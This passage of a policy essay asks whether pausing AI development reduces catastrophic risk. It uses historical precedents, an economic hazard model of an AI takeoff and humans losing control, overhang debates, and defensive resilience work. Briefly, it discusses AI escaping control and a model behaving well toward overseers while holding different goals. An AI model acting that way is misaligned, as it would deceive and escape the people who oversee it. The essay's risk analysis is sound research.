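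Critics of the Iran nuclear deal attacked its expiry clauses. Some limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would ease after ten years, and caps on Iran's enrichment level and stockpile of enriched uranium would end after fifteen. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, could by then have shrunk almost to zero. Supporters replied that inspections would continue after the caps ended and that fifteen years with neither an Iranian bomb nor a war to prevent one were worth having.

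The Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States withdrew in May 2018 under a new president. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

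Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Inspectors could not verify afterwards what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That September, Britain, France and Germany restored the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted. Iran is not among the nine nuclear states in SIPRI's 2026 count.

Measured by breakout time, Iran was more dangerous five years after the American withdrawal than it had been before the deal. It had used those years to install better centrifuges, and bombing could not remove what its engineers had learned. The deal may still have been useful, because without it Iran could have started the same work in 2015 from a breakout time of two or three months. Critics who worry about an agreement's time limit may be worrying about the wrong risk, since an American election ended this deal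 years before its first restrictions were due to expire.

### Research on dangerous viruses

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly in mammals. It affected only federal funding, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. Officials later exempted some of the projects they had stopped.

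The pause lasted a little over three years. During that time the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board debated which experiments needed extra oversight. Funding became available again in December 2017 under a new system. A health department panel would review proposals likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and the department would then decide whether to fund them.

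Officials resumed the work under rules that did not exist before the pause. It is hard to tell how much safer this made the research. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics complained that it worked in secret and that too few proposals reached it. In 2024 the government announced a broader policy to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and told officials to replace the new policy.

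Of these cases, this one comes closest to a pause that improved oversight without a scientific breakthrough. The government changed who had to approve an experiment and what they had to consider, even though nobody had found a way to make a more transmissible virus harmless. It also found a second halt easy to order because it funds much of this research and can withdraw the money, whereas few AI companies depend on public money in that way.

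### Facial recognition

Restrictions on facial recognition are the most direct precedent, because the technology is AI software that companies sell for profit. The restrictions mostly limited who could use it and left developers free to improve it.

California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras from January 2020, but legislators let the three-year law expire at the start of 2023. Virginia went further in 2021, barring local police from using the technology unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later, a new law let them use it if the software had scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in federal tests. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the city council allowed police to use it to investigate violent offences.

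All three restrictions ended within three years. The police still wanted the software, it kept improving, and rising crime made the ban in New Orleans politically harder to keep. But Virginia's new law introduced an accuracy requirement and said that a match could not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest. These rules gave people more protection against false matches in 2022 than they had in 2020, though they may have done little to limit mass surveillance.

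In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. This cost Amazon little, since police were a small part of its business. It also did little to keep facial recognition away from police, who could buy it from companies such as Clearview AI.

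### Scarce materials and weak demand

The hopeful reading of these cases is that delay can last for generations. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has stayed in force more than 30 years past its original term. This fits Bostrom's point that people may gain a capability and not use it.

On the less hopeful reading, the nuclear case is special. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can find. The compute needed for a given AI capability may have fallen threefold every year, but the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb has not. Developers also use existing AI models to build better ones, whereas a stock of uranium doesn't help anyone enrich the next batch. Many countries had little reason to want a bomb, since they could not sell it and some had a nuclear-armed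 ally to protect them. Where demand for a restricted technology was stronger, as in the Japanese navy or American police departments, people in government eventually abandoned the limits.

The cases cannot show which reading is right, partly because they are not a random sample. People remember the nuclear treaty because it was important and the naval treaty because a world war followed. A restriction that worked might leave no record of the technology it prevented, and one that failed within weeks might be forgotten. The sequence of events in each case also does not show what would have happened without the restriction.

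Facial recognition is the only case here that involves profitable, quickly improving software, and its restrictions were the shortest-lived. That is a bad sign for AI restrictions, but the facial recognition rules were also unusually weak. Each city or state acted alone, and its neighbours could still buy the same product. Nobody thought that one police department's use of facial recognition could kill everyone, so the rules never had the support that fear of nuclear war gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A treaty on frontier AI would have to overcome much stronger commercial pressure than the nuclear treaty did, but it could draw support from the fear that AI could kill everyone.

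Premise 3 therefore looks too strong as a general rule, though it may well be true of profitable software. Premise 4 is weaker, because the danger was rarely the same when these restrictions ended as when they began. Japan had a more aggressive government by 1936 and Iran had better centrifuges by 2023, while American virus research resumed under a review system and Virginia's police had to use more accurate software.

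## Whether a pause without new safety knowledge changes the total risk

In the historical cases, wars, elections and better equipment changed the danger while a restriction was in force. Even without such events, and even if nobody learns anything about making AI safe, a one-year government pause on AI development can do more than delay the same total risk by a year. It also changes how long people live alongside AI of a given capability and how fast developers move once they restart, and those two changes can raise or lower the total.

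Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates both effects for the last stretch of AI development, from when an AI can fully automate software engineering to when an AI beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that this takeoff would last 18 months at full speed. He also adopts the 75 per cent chance, from the Project's worked example, that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during the takeoff.

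### Adding up the hazard

The hazard rate in Gan's model is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*) per month.

Here *h* is the state hazard of the most capable model in use, *v* is the capability that developers gain each month, and *k* is the step hazard for each unit gained. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. It scales both hazards down, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves them.

The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a chance of about 11 per cent. A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard.

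If nobody learns anything, *S* never changes. The total step hazard then depends only on how far capability advances, because advancing twice as fast doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months. The total state hazard depends on how long the world spends at each level of capability.

As in Gan's model of agreements, a pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If developers then resume at exactly their old pace, a pause of *δ* months adds *δ* × *h* to the cumulative hazard and removes none. At the start of the takeoff, *h* is 0.00235 a month, so a 12-month pause adds 0.0282 and raises the risk from 75 to 75.7 per cent. By month 15, *h* is about 0.051, and the same pause would raise the risk to more than 86 per cent.

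A steady slowdown also raises the risk. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would reserve minimum shares of a company's compute for customers and for safety research. In the version Gan simulates, these compute floors cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of compute and lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research yields nothing, the floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer at every level of capability.

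Delaying the use of new models for research does even worse. Gan simulates a rule that makes developers do their research with models from 21 months earlier. That delay is far longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants, but it works in a similar way. The rule slows progress most near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, so it adds 16.8 points to the total risk if safety research yields nothing.

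### Restarting with more compute

So far, a pause without learning looks harmless at best, and it looks worse if companies keep acquiring chips while they wait. Gan assumes the same growth in compute as in his model of agreements, so a lab that pauses for a year restarts with four times the compute and twice the research speed.

Gan's equation 23 compares the state hazard of living with the paused model to the state hazard the world avoids later because the lab moves through every remaining level faster than it would have without the pause. For a pause at the start, the first is the 0.0282 above and the second is 0.201, about 29 per cent of all the state hazard in the takeoff. The speed-up is greatest early on, but even the last and most dangerous levels take about a quarter less time.

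The cumulative hazard changes by 0.0282 − 0.201, or −0.173. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 per cent, even without new safety knowledge.

A later pause removes about as much risk as an earlier one, but it adds more because the paused model is more dangerous. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts in month 12.8. A 12-month pause that starts after that raises the total risk, by 7.7 points if it starts in month 15.

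| If safety research yields nothing | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | +5.4 points | +1.7 points |
| Research with older models | +16.8 points | +14.5 points |
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 points | −2.3 points |
| Latest month in which a 12-month pause can start and still reduce risk | 12.8 | 30 |

Gan set the floors and the lag so that each would use a year of delay, the same as the pause. The pause lowers the risk while the floors and the lag raise it, because the extra time falls at different points in the takeoff. A pause at the start puts all the extra time at the safest level and shortens the rest of the takeoff.

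This result contradicts the strong conclusion that delay leaves the total risk unchanged. But it gives little support to the hope that a pause will lead to more careful development, because in this calculation the benefit comes entirely from rushing through the dangerous levels afterwards.

### What the result depends on

The pause lowers total risk only if state hazard rises steeply with capability. In Gan's scenario, capability passes its halfway point only in month 15.1, and three quarters of the danger comes after that. If state hazard were the same at every capability level, faster progress later could not make up for the wait, because a 12-month pause at the start still delays the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months, and each of those months would add hazard. If the same total state hazard were spread evenly over the original 18 months, the pause would raise the risk by about 4.6 points,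 almost exactly the amount by which it lowers risk in Gan's scenario.

Stronger models are plausibly more dangerous to have around, since they are better able to escape control. How steeply the danger rises is a guess. Gan chose to put three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale and to split hazard equally between state and step hazard.

The calculation also covers only the takeoff. Gan suggests that the danger might end there because an AI at that level, if still under control, can help align its successors. But such help would produce new safety knowledge, which this case rules out. Without it, the final model's state hazard would be about 0.6 a month, even in the version of the scenario that keeps the full-speed risk at 75 per cent. If that hazard continued for a year after the takeoff, the chance of avoiding catastrophe that year would be less than one in a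 thousand. An earlier pause would then have postponed a near-certain disaster by about five months.

The starting figure is also a problem, because people who put the risk at 75 per cent presumably expect some safety research to work. When Gan removes all the benefit of safety research but keeps the dangers of the AI systems themselves fixed, the full-speed risk rises to 99.6 per cent, and an early pause lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

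Finally, the saving depends on compute continuing to grow during the pause. Under the proposal to make only inference chips, developers would restart with little more training compute than they had when they stopped, and most of the saving would disappear. That rule would keep an agreement stable for longer, but it would also remove the only benefit a pause has here when nobody learns anything. Gan also leaves out rivals and assumes that the lab follows the rules.

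The paper is a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says that he checked the output himself. He describes the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates. Forecasters and AI researchers he cites put the risk much lower, at 5 to 25 per cent, though over different periods. The early pause removes about an eighth of the cumulative hazard, however large that hazard is, so a 10 per cent risk would fall to about 8.8 per cent. The formulas show the direction in which each assumption changes the result, but they provide no evidence that a real pause would lower the risk by 4.7 points, or at all.

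### The overhang worry

Many people fear the fast restart that lowers the risk in Gan's scenario. They call the unused compute or know-how that builds up during a restriction an overhang. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, gives the example of a six-month pause. Hardware keeps improving during the pause, so when it ends, companies rush to use six months of better chips at once. They might then go straight to an AI much more powerful than any yet studied, whereas gradual progress would have let them find and fix problems in relatively simple systems first.

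AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple pictures of what happens when a restriction on training compute ends. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. Or AI might catch up with where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere in between, but does not know where.

Gan's scenario also falls between no catch-up and full catch-up. After a 12-month pause at the start, the takeoff would end in month 30 if progress resumed at the old rate, and in month 18 if the lab caught up fully. In his calculation it ends a little after month 23, so the lab makes up about seven of the twelve months, which is a substantial overhang but far from a sudden jump.

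How much developers could catch up after a pause depends partly on whether they can use a large amount of new compute well. AI Impacts asks how much weaker a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 (released in 2023) would have been. If it would have been much weaker, compute alone is not enough for progress, and a pause that also slowed research would leave less to catch up on. Experience also matters, since a training run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better if the same developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

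AI progress also speeds up further AI progress. Better models help with research, bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and produce data for the next model. AI Impacts thinks full catch-up is less likely because a pause interrupts all of this. Gan's model includes the speedup in research, but it assumes that the supply of compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are.

An overhang does harm only if developers can suddenly use it. A stable restriction that nobody can evade leaves the unused compute idle. AI Impacts notes that a limit could end suddenly if it expired, if courts struck it down, or if a rival's breakthrough frightened a government into repealing it. A limit that rises gradually would release the unused compute more slowly. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, doubts that politicians would manage such a gradual exit. Even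 if they did, she argues, the compute available for training would grow faster during the exit than it would have without a pause.

Other ways of slowing AI need not create an overhang. AI Impacts gives the examples of making compute more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas. In both cases, developers have fewer unused resources to draw on when the restriction ends.

### Rebounds in other technologies

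Rebounds after a pause are hard to find in other technologies. Among several hundred graphs of technological progress, only the land speed record shows a reasonably clear case of faster growth after an outside interruption. The record stopped rising in 1939, when industry turned to the war. Engineers kept improving engines for aircraft, and jet engines became widely available to private buyers after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite get back to its old trend, and then stalled again.

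Other interruptions do not fit the pattern. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but it paused because the next design needed three technical changes at once, not because of a rule. Industry became more productive during Prohibition in the United States, yet Americans drank less alcohol after it ended in 1933 than before it began. The burst of warship building after the Washington Naval Treaty looks more like a rebound, but a world war explains much of it.

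Rebounds might be rare for several reasons. Governments seldom remove a restriction completely. For example, scientists who had stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 resumed them under strict guidelines. Investors move their money elsewhere during a ban, and students choose other careers. AI companies also buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a long pause might slow progress in chips too.

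This evidence makes a complete rebound less likely, but it is weak evidence about AI. Racing cars had little economic or military value, and jet engine makers did not depend on them. Companies and governments would have much stronger reasons to prepare for the end of an AI pause. They might keep ordering chips throughout a pause they expected to last only a year, but many would not if they expected it to last decades. An overhang therefore seems more likely after a short pause with a known end date than after a moratorium whose end nobody can predict.

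### Hazard that rises faster than speed

Whether a rebound is dangerous depends on whether step hazard per month is proportional to speed, as Gan's result requires. Suppose it is, and developers make one unit of progress in each of two years, with a step hazard of 0.1 per unit. The total is 0.2. If they instead make no progress in the first year and two units in the second, the second year's hazard doubles to 0.2, so the total is the same.

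Now suppose the hazard rises with the square of speed. Two units of progress in one year then carry a hazard of 0.4, twice the hazard of the same progress spread over two years. There is good reason to expect something like this, because when models improve quickly, developers have less time to test each one before they build the next. They might build a dangerous model before they understand the warning signs in a weaker one.

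Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study this choice for technology in general and also separate state hazard from step hazard. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they explain that running dangerous experiments sooner does not by itself change the cumulative risk. However, faster growth does raise that risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. The safest growth rate may then be limited, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

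This could overturn Gan's result. If step hazard per month rose with the square of speed, and the full-speed risk were still 75 per cent, the faster restart after his early pause would add about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.201 of state hazard the pause saves. With the 0.0282 from the pause itself, the total risk would rise to about 78 per cent. The pause stops lowering the total risk once step hazard per month rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed, and nobody has measured the actual power.

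Developers could avoid the rush by restarting at their old pace. In Gan's scenario, a lab that has waited a year can do this by using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. But then it gives up the faster crossing that made the pause worthwhile, and the risk rises by the 0.7 points calculated earlier. So if nobody learns anything during the pause, restarting at the old pace slightly raises the total risk, and restarting faster lowers it only if speed itself adds little danger.

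Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". This depends on growth reducing risk in two ways: people find technical solutions sooner, and as they get richer they become willing to pay more for safety. It is therefore not a general argument against pausing. The first effect is missing if alignment research yields nothing. The second helps only if there is some kind of safety to buy, such as slower use of dangerous models or better defences against them. In the same passage they accept that permanent stagnation can lower the risk of new technology, because people never carry out the dangerous experiments. A moratorium that holds permanently therefore differs from a pause, which only delays those experiments.

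### Capping the risk itself

A regulator could try to prevent a dangerous rush by limiting risk instead of research. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors judge how much existential risk each frontier company creates, and that the government cap it at, for example, 1 per cent a month. Developers could then move only as fast as the safety of their systems allowed.

Gan tests a similar ceiling, a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. At full speed, the companies would exceed it from month 13.1. He also requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the leader. An 18-month takeoff may therefore last at most 30 months.

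The final model's state hazard, before any safety knowledge, is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Gan assumes that one halving takes 2.9 months if a lab puts all its compute into safety research. The lab therefore needs at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no plan could both stay under the ceiling and finish within 30 months.

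If safety research yielded nothing, the companies could never build the final model without breaking the ceiling, so the ceiling would become a moratorium on further progress. Even this would not make the world safe, because the ceiling limits the hazard in each month but not the number of months. A company could stop just below the ceiling and keep running its dangerous models. At a hazard of 0.0492 a month, the chance of catastrophe would be 45 per cent over one year and about 77 per cent over 30 months, slightly more than the risk of going through the whole takeoff at full speed. A useful cap would therefore have to limit the total hazard as well, or force companies to withdraw models that stayed dangerous.

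The more promising plan in Gan's paper uses the growing supply of compute for safety. For the first year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops AI at the old pace with an eighth of its compute and keeps using the rest for safety. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers would get no AI services from the lab for 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13 per cent of the value of those services. The plan avoids a rush, but it depends entirely on the lab learning something about safety during the pause.

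### Whether a pause stops the learning

Belrose's main objection to a pause in 2023 was that alignment researchers need to test their ideas, see what goes wrong and try again. If nobody could build anything stronger than GPT-4, she argued, they would be stuck testing on models that developers could already align fairly well. She also thought that alignment research and research on making models more capable were almost inseparable, so it might be impossible to stop one and still have the other flourish.

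As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory. She thinks much of this work was useless or worse, because it left the field with misleading ideas that nobody could test. If she is right, people should expect a pause to produce no new safety knowledge.

In the replies that Astral Codex Ten describes, Daniel Filan objected that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one of the works Belrose criticised, got some things right and even described something like the direction of later alignment research. Others, including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, disputed that good behaviour in language models shows that alignment is going well, and the debate did not settle the question. A model might behave well towards people who have power over it and still have different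 goals from theirs. Researchers could then get encouraging experimental results without learning whether the model was safe.

Another reply is that researchers do need strong models, so the pause should come later, just before AI becomes dangerous. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "surgical pause". Its obvious weakness is that developers may not know when they have reached that point. But Belrose's objection applies much less to a pause today than to one in 2023, because researchers can now study far more capable models. Amodei reasoned similarly when he argued that a pause made little sense then but slower progress would be useful now.

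Her objection also applies mainly to limits on training. AI Impacts points out that a developer could train a model, keep it from the public and share it with safety researchers, who could study it while the world avoided most of the danger of wide use. Training the model would still carry the step hazard, and this approach would do little to help the rest of society adapt.

Gan uses a model to compare 12-month pauses that start at different times. In each, the lab moves its capability research compute into safety research and later resumes at the old pace. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results remain useful for stronger models, the best time to pause is at the very start of the takeoff, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. An immediate pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, because waiting leaves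 more of the dangerous period unprotected. A later pause is clearly better only if half of what researchers learn also stops being useful as models improve. The best start is then month 9.2, which cuts the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

That is a small gain from waiting for better models. However, the earliest pause in this comparison begins with an AI that can automate software engineering, which is far beyond GPT-4, so Gan's results don't address Belrose's complaint about pausing in 2023. They suggest that once models are good enough to learn from, people should not wait too long for better ones.

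What people do during the pause matters much more. In the comparison below, the lab either moves its research compute into safety or uses all of it to serve customers. In the second case it still learns at half its usual speed, for instance by studying its released models. Each pause lasts 12 months and starts at the best time for its kind, and the lab restarts with all the compute it has gained.

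| Productivity of safety research | Fall in risk with safety work | Fall in risk with all compute serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 54.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Half as productive | 35.0 points | 8.2 points |
| A quarter as productive | 20.8 points | 6.4 points |

If safety research yields nothing and the pauses start on the same dates as in the top row, the first kind of pause lowers the risk by only 4.9 points and the second by 3.6. More than 90% of the benefit of the pause with safety work therefore comes from new safety knowledge.

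Much of that benefit is assumed, however, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan took the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside risk assessments could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, treated this as equivalent to a 12-month pause, and set the productivity of safety research to match. At that setting, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. A model fitted this way can be expected to favour pauses with safety work.

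An early pause could still be worthwhile if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes. If the lab restarts at its old pace, so that growing compute gives it no advantage, a month's pause at the start of the takeoff adds so little state hazard that removing just 0.17 per cent of later hazard would offset it. That is about a fiftieth of the reduction Gan assumes. By month 15, the pause would have to remove almost 5 per cent.

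## Whether society can become harder to harm in the meantime

Besides doing safety research, people could use a delay to make society more resilient, meaning better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm by AI systems that already exist. If alignment research yields nothing, an AI built in twenty years may be as misaligned as one built today, but it could face better-secured computers, cleaner indoor air and governments that have practised recovering from an attack.

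So far the arithmetic has used one number, *p*, for the chance that building a dangerous system ends in catastrophe. The effect of resilience is easier to see if we replace *p* with two numbers:

expected harm = *B* × *q* × *D*

*B* is still the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, *q* is the chance that the system gets past society's defences, and *D* is the harm it then does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a moratorium is sure to lapse, so *B* is 1, while *q* is 50 per cent and *D* is ten million deaths. The expected harm is five million deaths. If people use the moratorium to reduce *q* to 30 per cent and *D* to five million, the expected harm falls to 1.5 million deaths, even though somebody still builds the system and it is just as misaligned.

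Planning for recovery helps less against extinction, which leaves nobody to recover, unless it lets some people survive a disaster that would otherwise have killed everyone. Another difficulty is that *q* describes a single attempt, and there may be many. If each of twenty independent attempts has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it is still 18 per cent. The forum post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes a related "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must secure many weak points but an attacker needs only one. As more actors become able to build dangerous systems, defences therefore have to improve just to keep the total risk from rising.

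### What defenders could do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five stages: somebody develops a capability, others get access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions act on the first two stages. Adaptation, in the paper's sense, takes those as given and acts on the other three. Against a terrorist attack on a power grid, for example, states could cooperate to catch the attackers before they strike, utilities could find and patch flaws in their systems, and cities could rehearse restarting the grid and equip hospitals to run on backup power during an outage.

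They apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand important decisions to AI. Governments could forbid this in some roles until the systems had proved trustworthy, require human approval in others, and remove an AI that made harmful decisions. They also suggest making AI systems act as people wish even where people can't supervise them, but that is alignment, so it isn't available if alignment research has failed.

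Defenders can prepare more precisely once they know which dangerous capabilities to expect. Pilz and colleagues expect the companies that spend most on compute to develop models with these capabilities first, because the efficiency gains that let small developers catch up also let large ones train better models. This leaves a "critical period" before a capability spreads. They want developers to test for such capabilities, tell governments what they find, and use their best models for defence. This head start would help most against individuals with little compute and least against states close to the frontier. In some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that defenders could not stop them even with a better model.

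Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this window an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a given capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the grid, away from people forever, because it gets so cheap that they would eventually have to watch almost everyone. She would use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new AI capabilities into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Governments could lengthen the buffer by slightly slowing the capability's spread or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

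Suppose a hacking capability spreads four to seven months after it first appears, in line with the measured lags, and patching critical systems takes twelve months. Those systems are exposed for five to eight months. If the chance of a disastrous attack is 3 per cent for each month of exposure, the total risk is 14 to 22 per cent. A restriction that delayed the spread to twelve months after the capability first appears would eliminate this exposure, as would a forecast that let operators start patching eight months sooner. In this example, a month of warning reduces exposure as much as a month of delay, and it doesn't require a treaty.

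A ban on publishing model weights, or a worldwide halt to training that began after the capability appeared, would lengthen the buffer much more than a halt by only the leading companies, whose followers would keep catching up, though more slowly. A halt that began before the capability appeared would give defenders time for general precautions, but they would not yet have a model they could use to find the specific flaws to fix.

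In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most. They would rather build resilience directly, by paying people to report flaws in hospital and power systems and giving schools and small agencies AI tools to test their own security. They point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software unexpected input. Fuzzers have long done this on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them, yet they have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems.

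Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds knocking major websites offline. They also warn that if a government relies on restriction alone, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be greater because nobody had prepared. This is a good argument for using a delay to prepare, but only a weak argument against delaying. In the patching example, an extra five months could remove all the exposure.

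Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without handing more power to central authorities. He calls this "d/acc", for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Critics in AI safety told him that this might work over half a century, but that superintelligence could be only six years away. Buterin replied in *d/acc* (2025) by proposing a reserve power to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week, and the bodies could not authorise one chip without authorising all of them.

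Buterin accepts such a short pause because he thinks a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The ratio is rhetorical, but if he is even roughly right, a brief pause after a frightening incident could do more for resilience than a long moratorium without urgency.

### Giving defenders the first look

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make software harder to attack. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

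Some of the partners fixed the flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in its Firefox browser, ten times as many as it had found in an older version of the browser with another Claude model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90 per cent.

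These projects fixed far fewer flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Some maintainers reportedly asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up (HotHardware, *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public record, which on 9 November listed 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

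The true number of fixes is probably higher. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, noted in September that Anthropic updated the record only occasionally, in bulk, and that it did not match the company's own claim of 421 fixes. The count also seems to leave out fixes partners made in their own products, since Mozilla's 271 alone would exceed it. Some findings were not worth fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier is sceptical of the whole exercise. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details that would let outsiders check.

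Even if the real number of fixes were several times higher, most of the findings would still be unfixed after seven months. Seven months is also the longest measured lag in hacking ability, so followers might be about to catch up with Mythos, but it may take them longer because models improved unusually fast that April. The exposure has done little visible damage so far. VulnCheck credits 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have used.

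The contrast between Mozilla and the volunteer projects suggests that early access helps organisations that have staff to act on it. Organisations without such staff would gain little from more time unless somebody paid for the repairs. AI can also do part of the repair work. Claude Security, a product based on a different model, finds flaws and proposes patches. Companies using it fixed 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

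A published patch also shows attackers how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it, according to Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. Open-weight models can already turn such patches into working attacks cheaply. The twelve months in the patching example must therefore include the time users take to install a fix, which may be most of that period for hospital equipment or a power station.

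### Preparing for engineered pandemics

Many defences against disease work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. Cleaner air, for example, helps against engineered viruses as well as natural ones. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected could cut it another threefold, and strengthening the immune system in the airways could cut it a further 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut the spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number down to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

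These are guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone adopts the measures. If clean air reached only the places where half of all infections happen, its benefit would fall from fourfold to 1.6-fold, and the combined benefit of all the measures would fall to about 7-fold. Each measles case would still infect two people, but a virus that infects three people per case, roughly like the first strain of Covid-19, would die out. If the tests also failed to detect a new virus, the combined benefit would fall to 2.4-fold, and the Covid-like virus would keep spreading too. Buterin therefore wants monitoring that can detect unknown genetic sequences, since ordinary PCR tests find only the viruses that laboratories know to look for.

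An attacker also has to get materials and equipment, and needs practical laboratory skill that a chatbot can't fully supply. Kapoor and Narayanan would add obstacles at these steps, for example by screening DNA orders better and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. All these measures would help against natural outbreaks and human terrorists even if dangerous AI never arrived, which makes them easier to justify than most AI policy. Governments would need years to refit buildings and expand vaccine production, so a pause of a few months would help little, but a ten-year moratorium could give them time for most of the work.

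### Whether people would use the time

Yudkowsky doubts that people build defences ahead of a threat. When people began to develop delusions after long conversations with chatbots, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of their delusions. He also points out that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down gain-of-function research nor invested massively in preventing the next pandemic.

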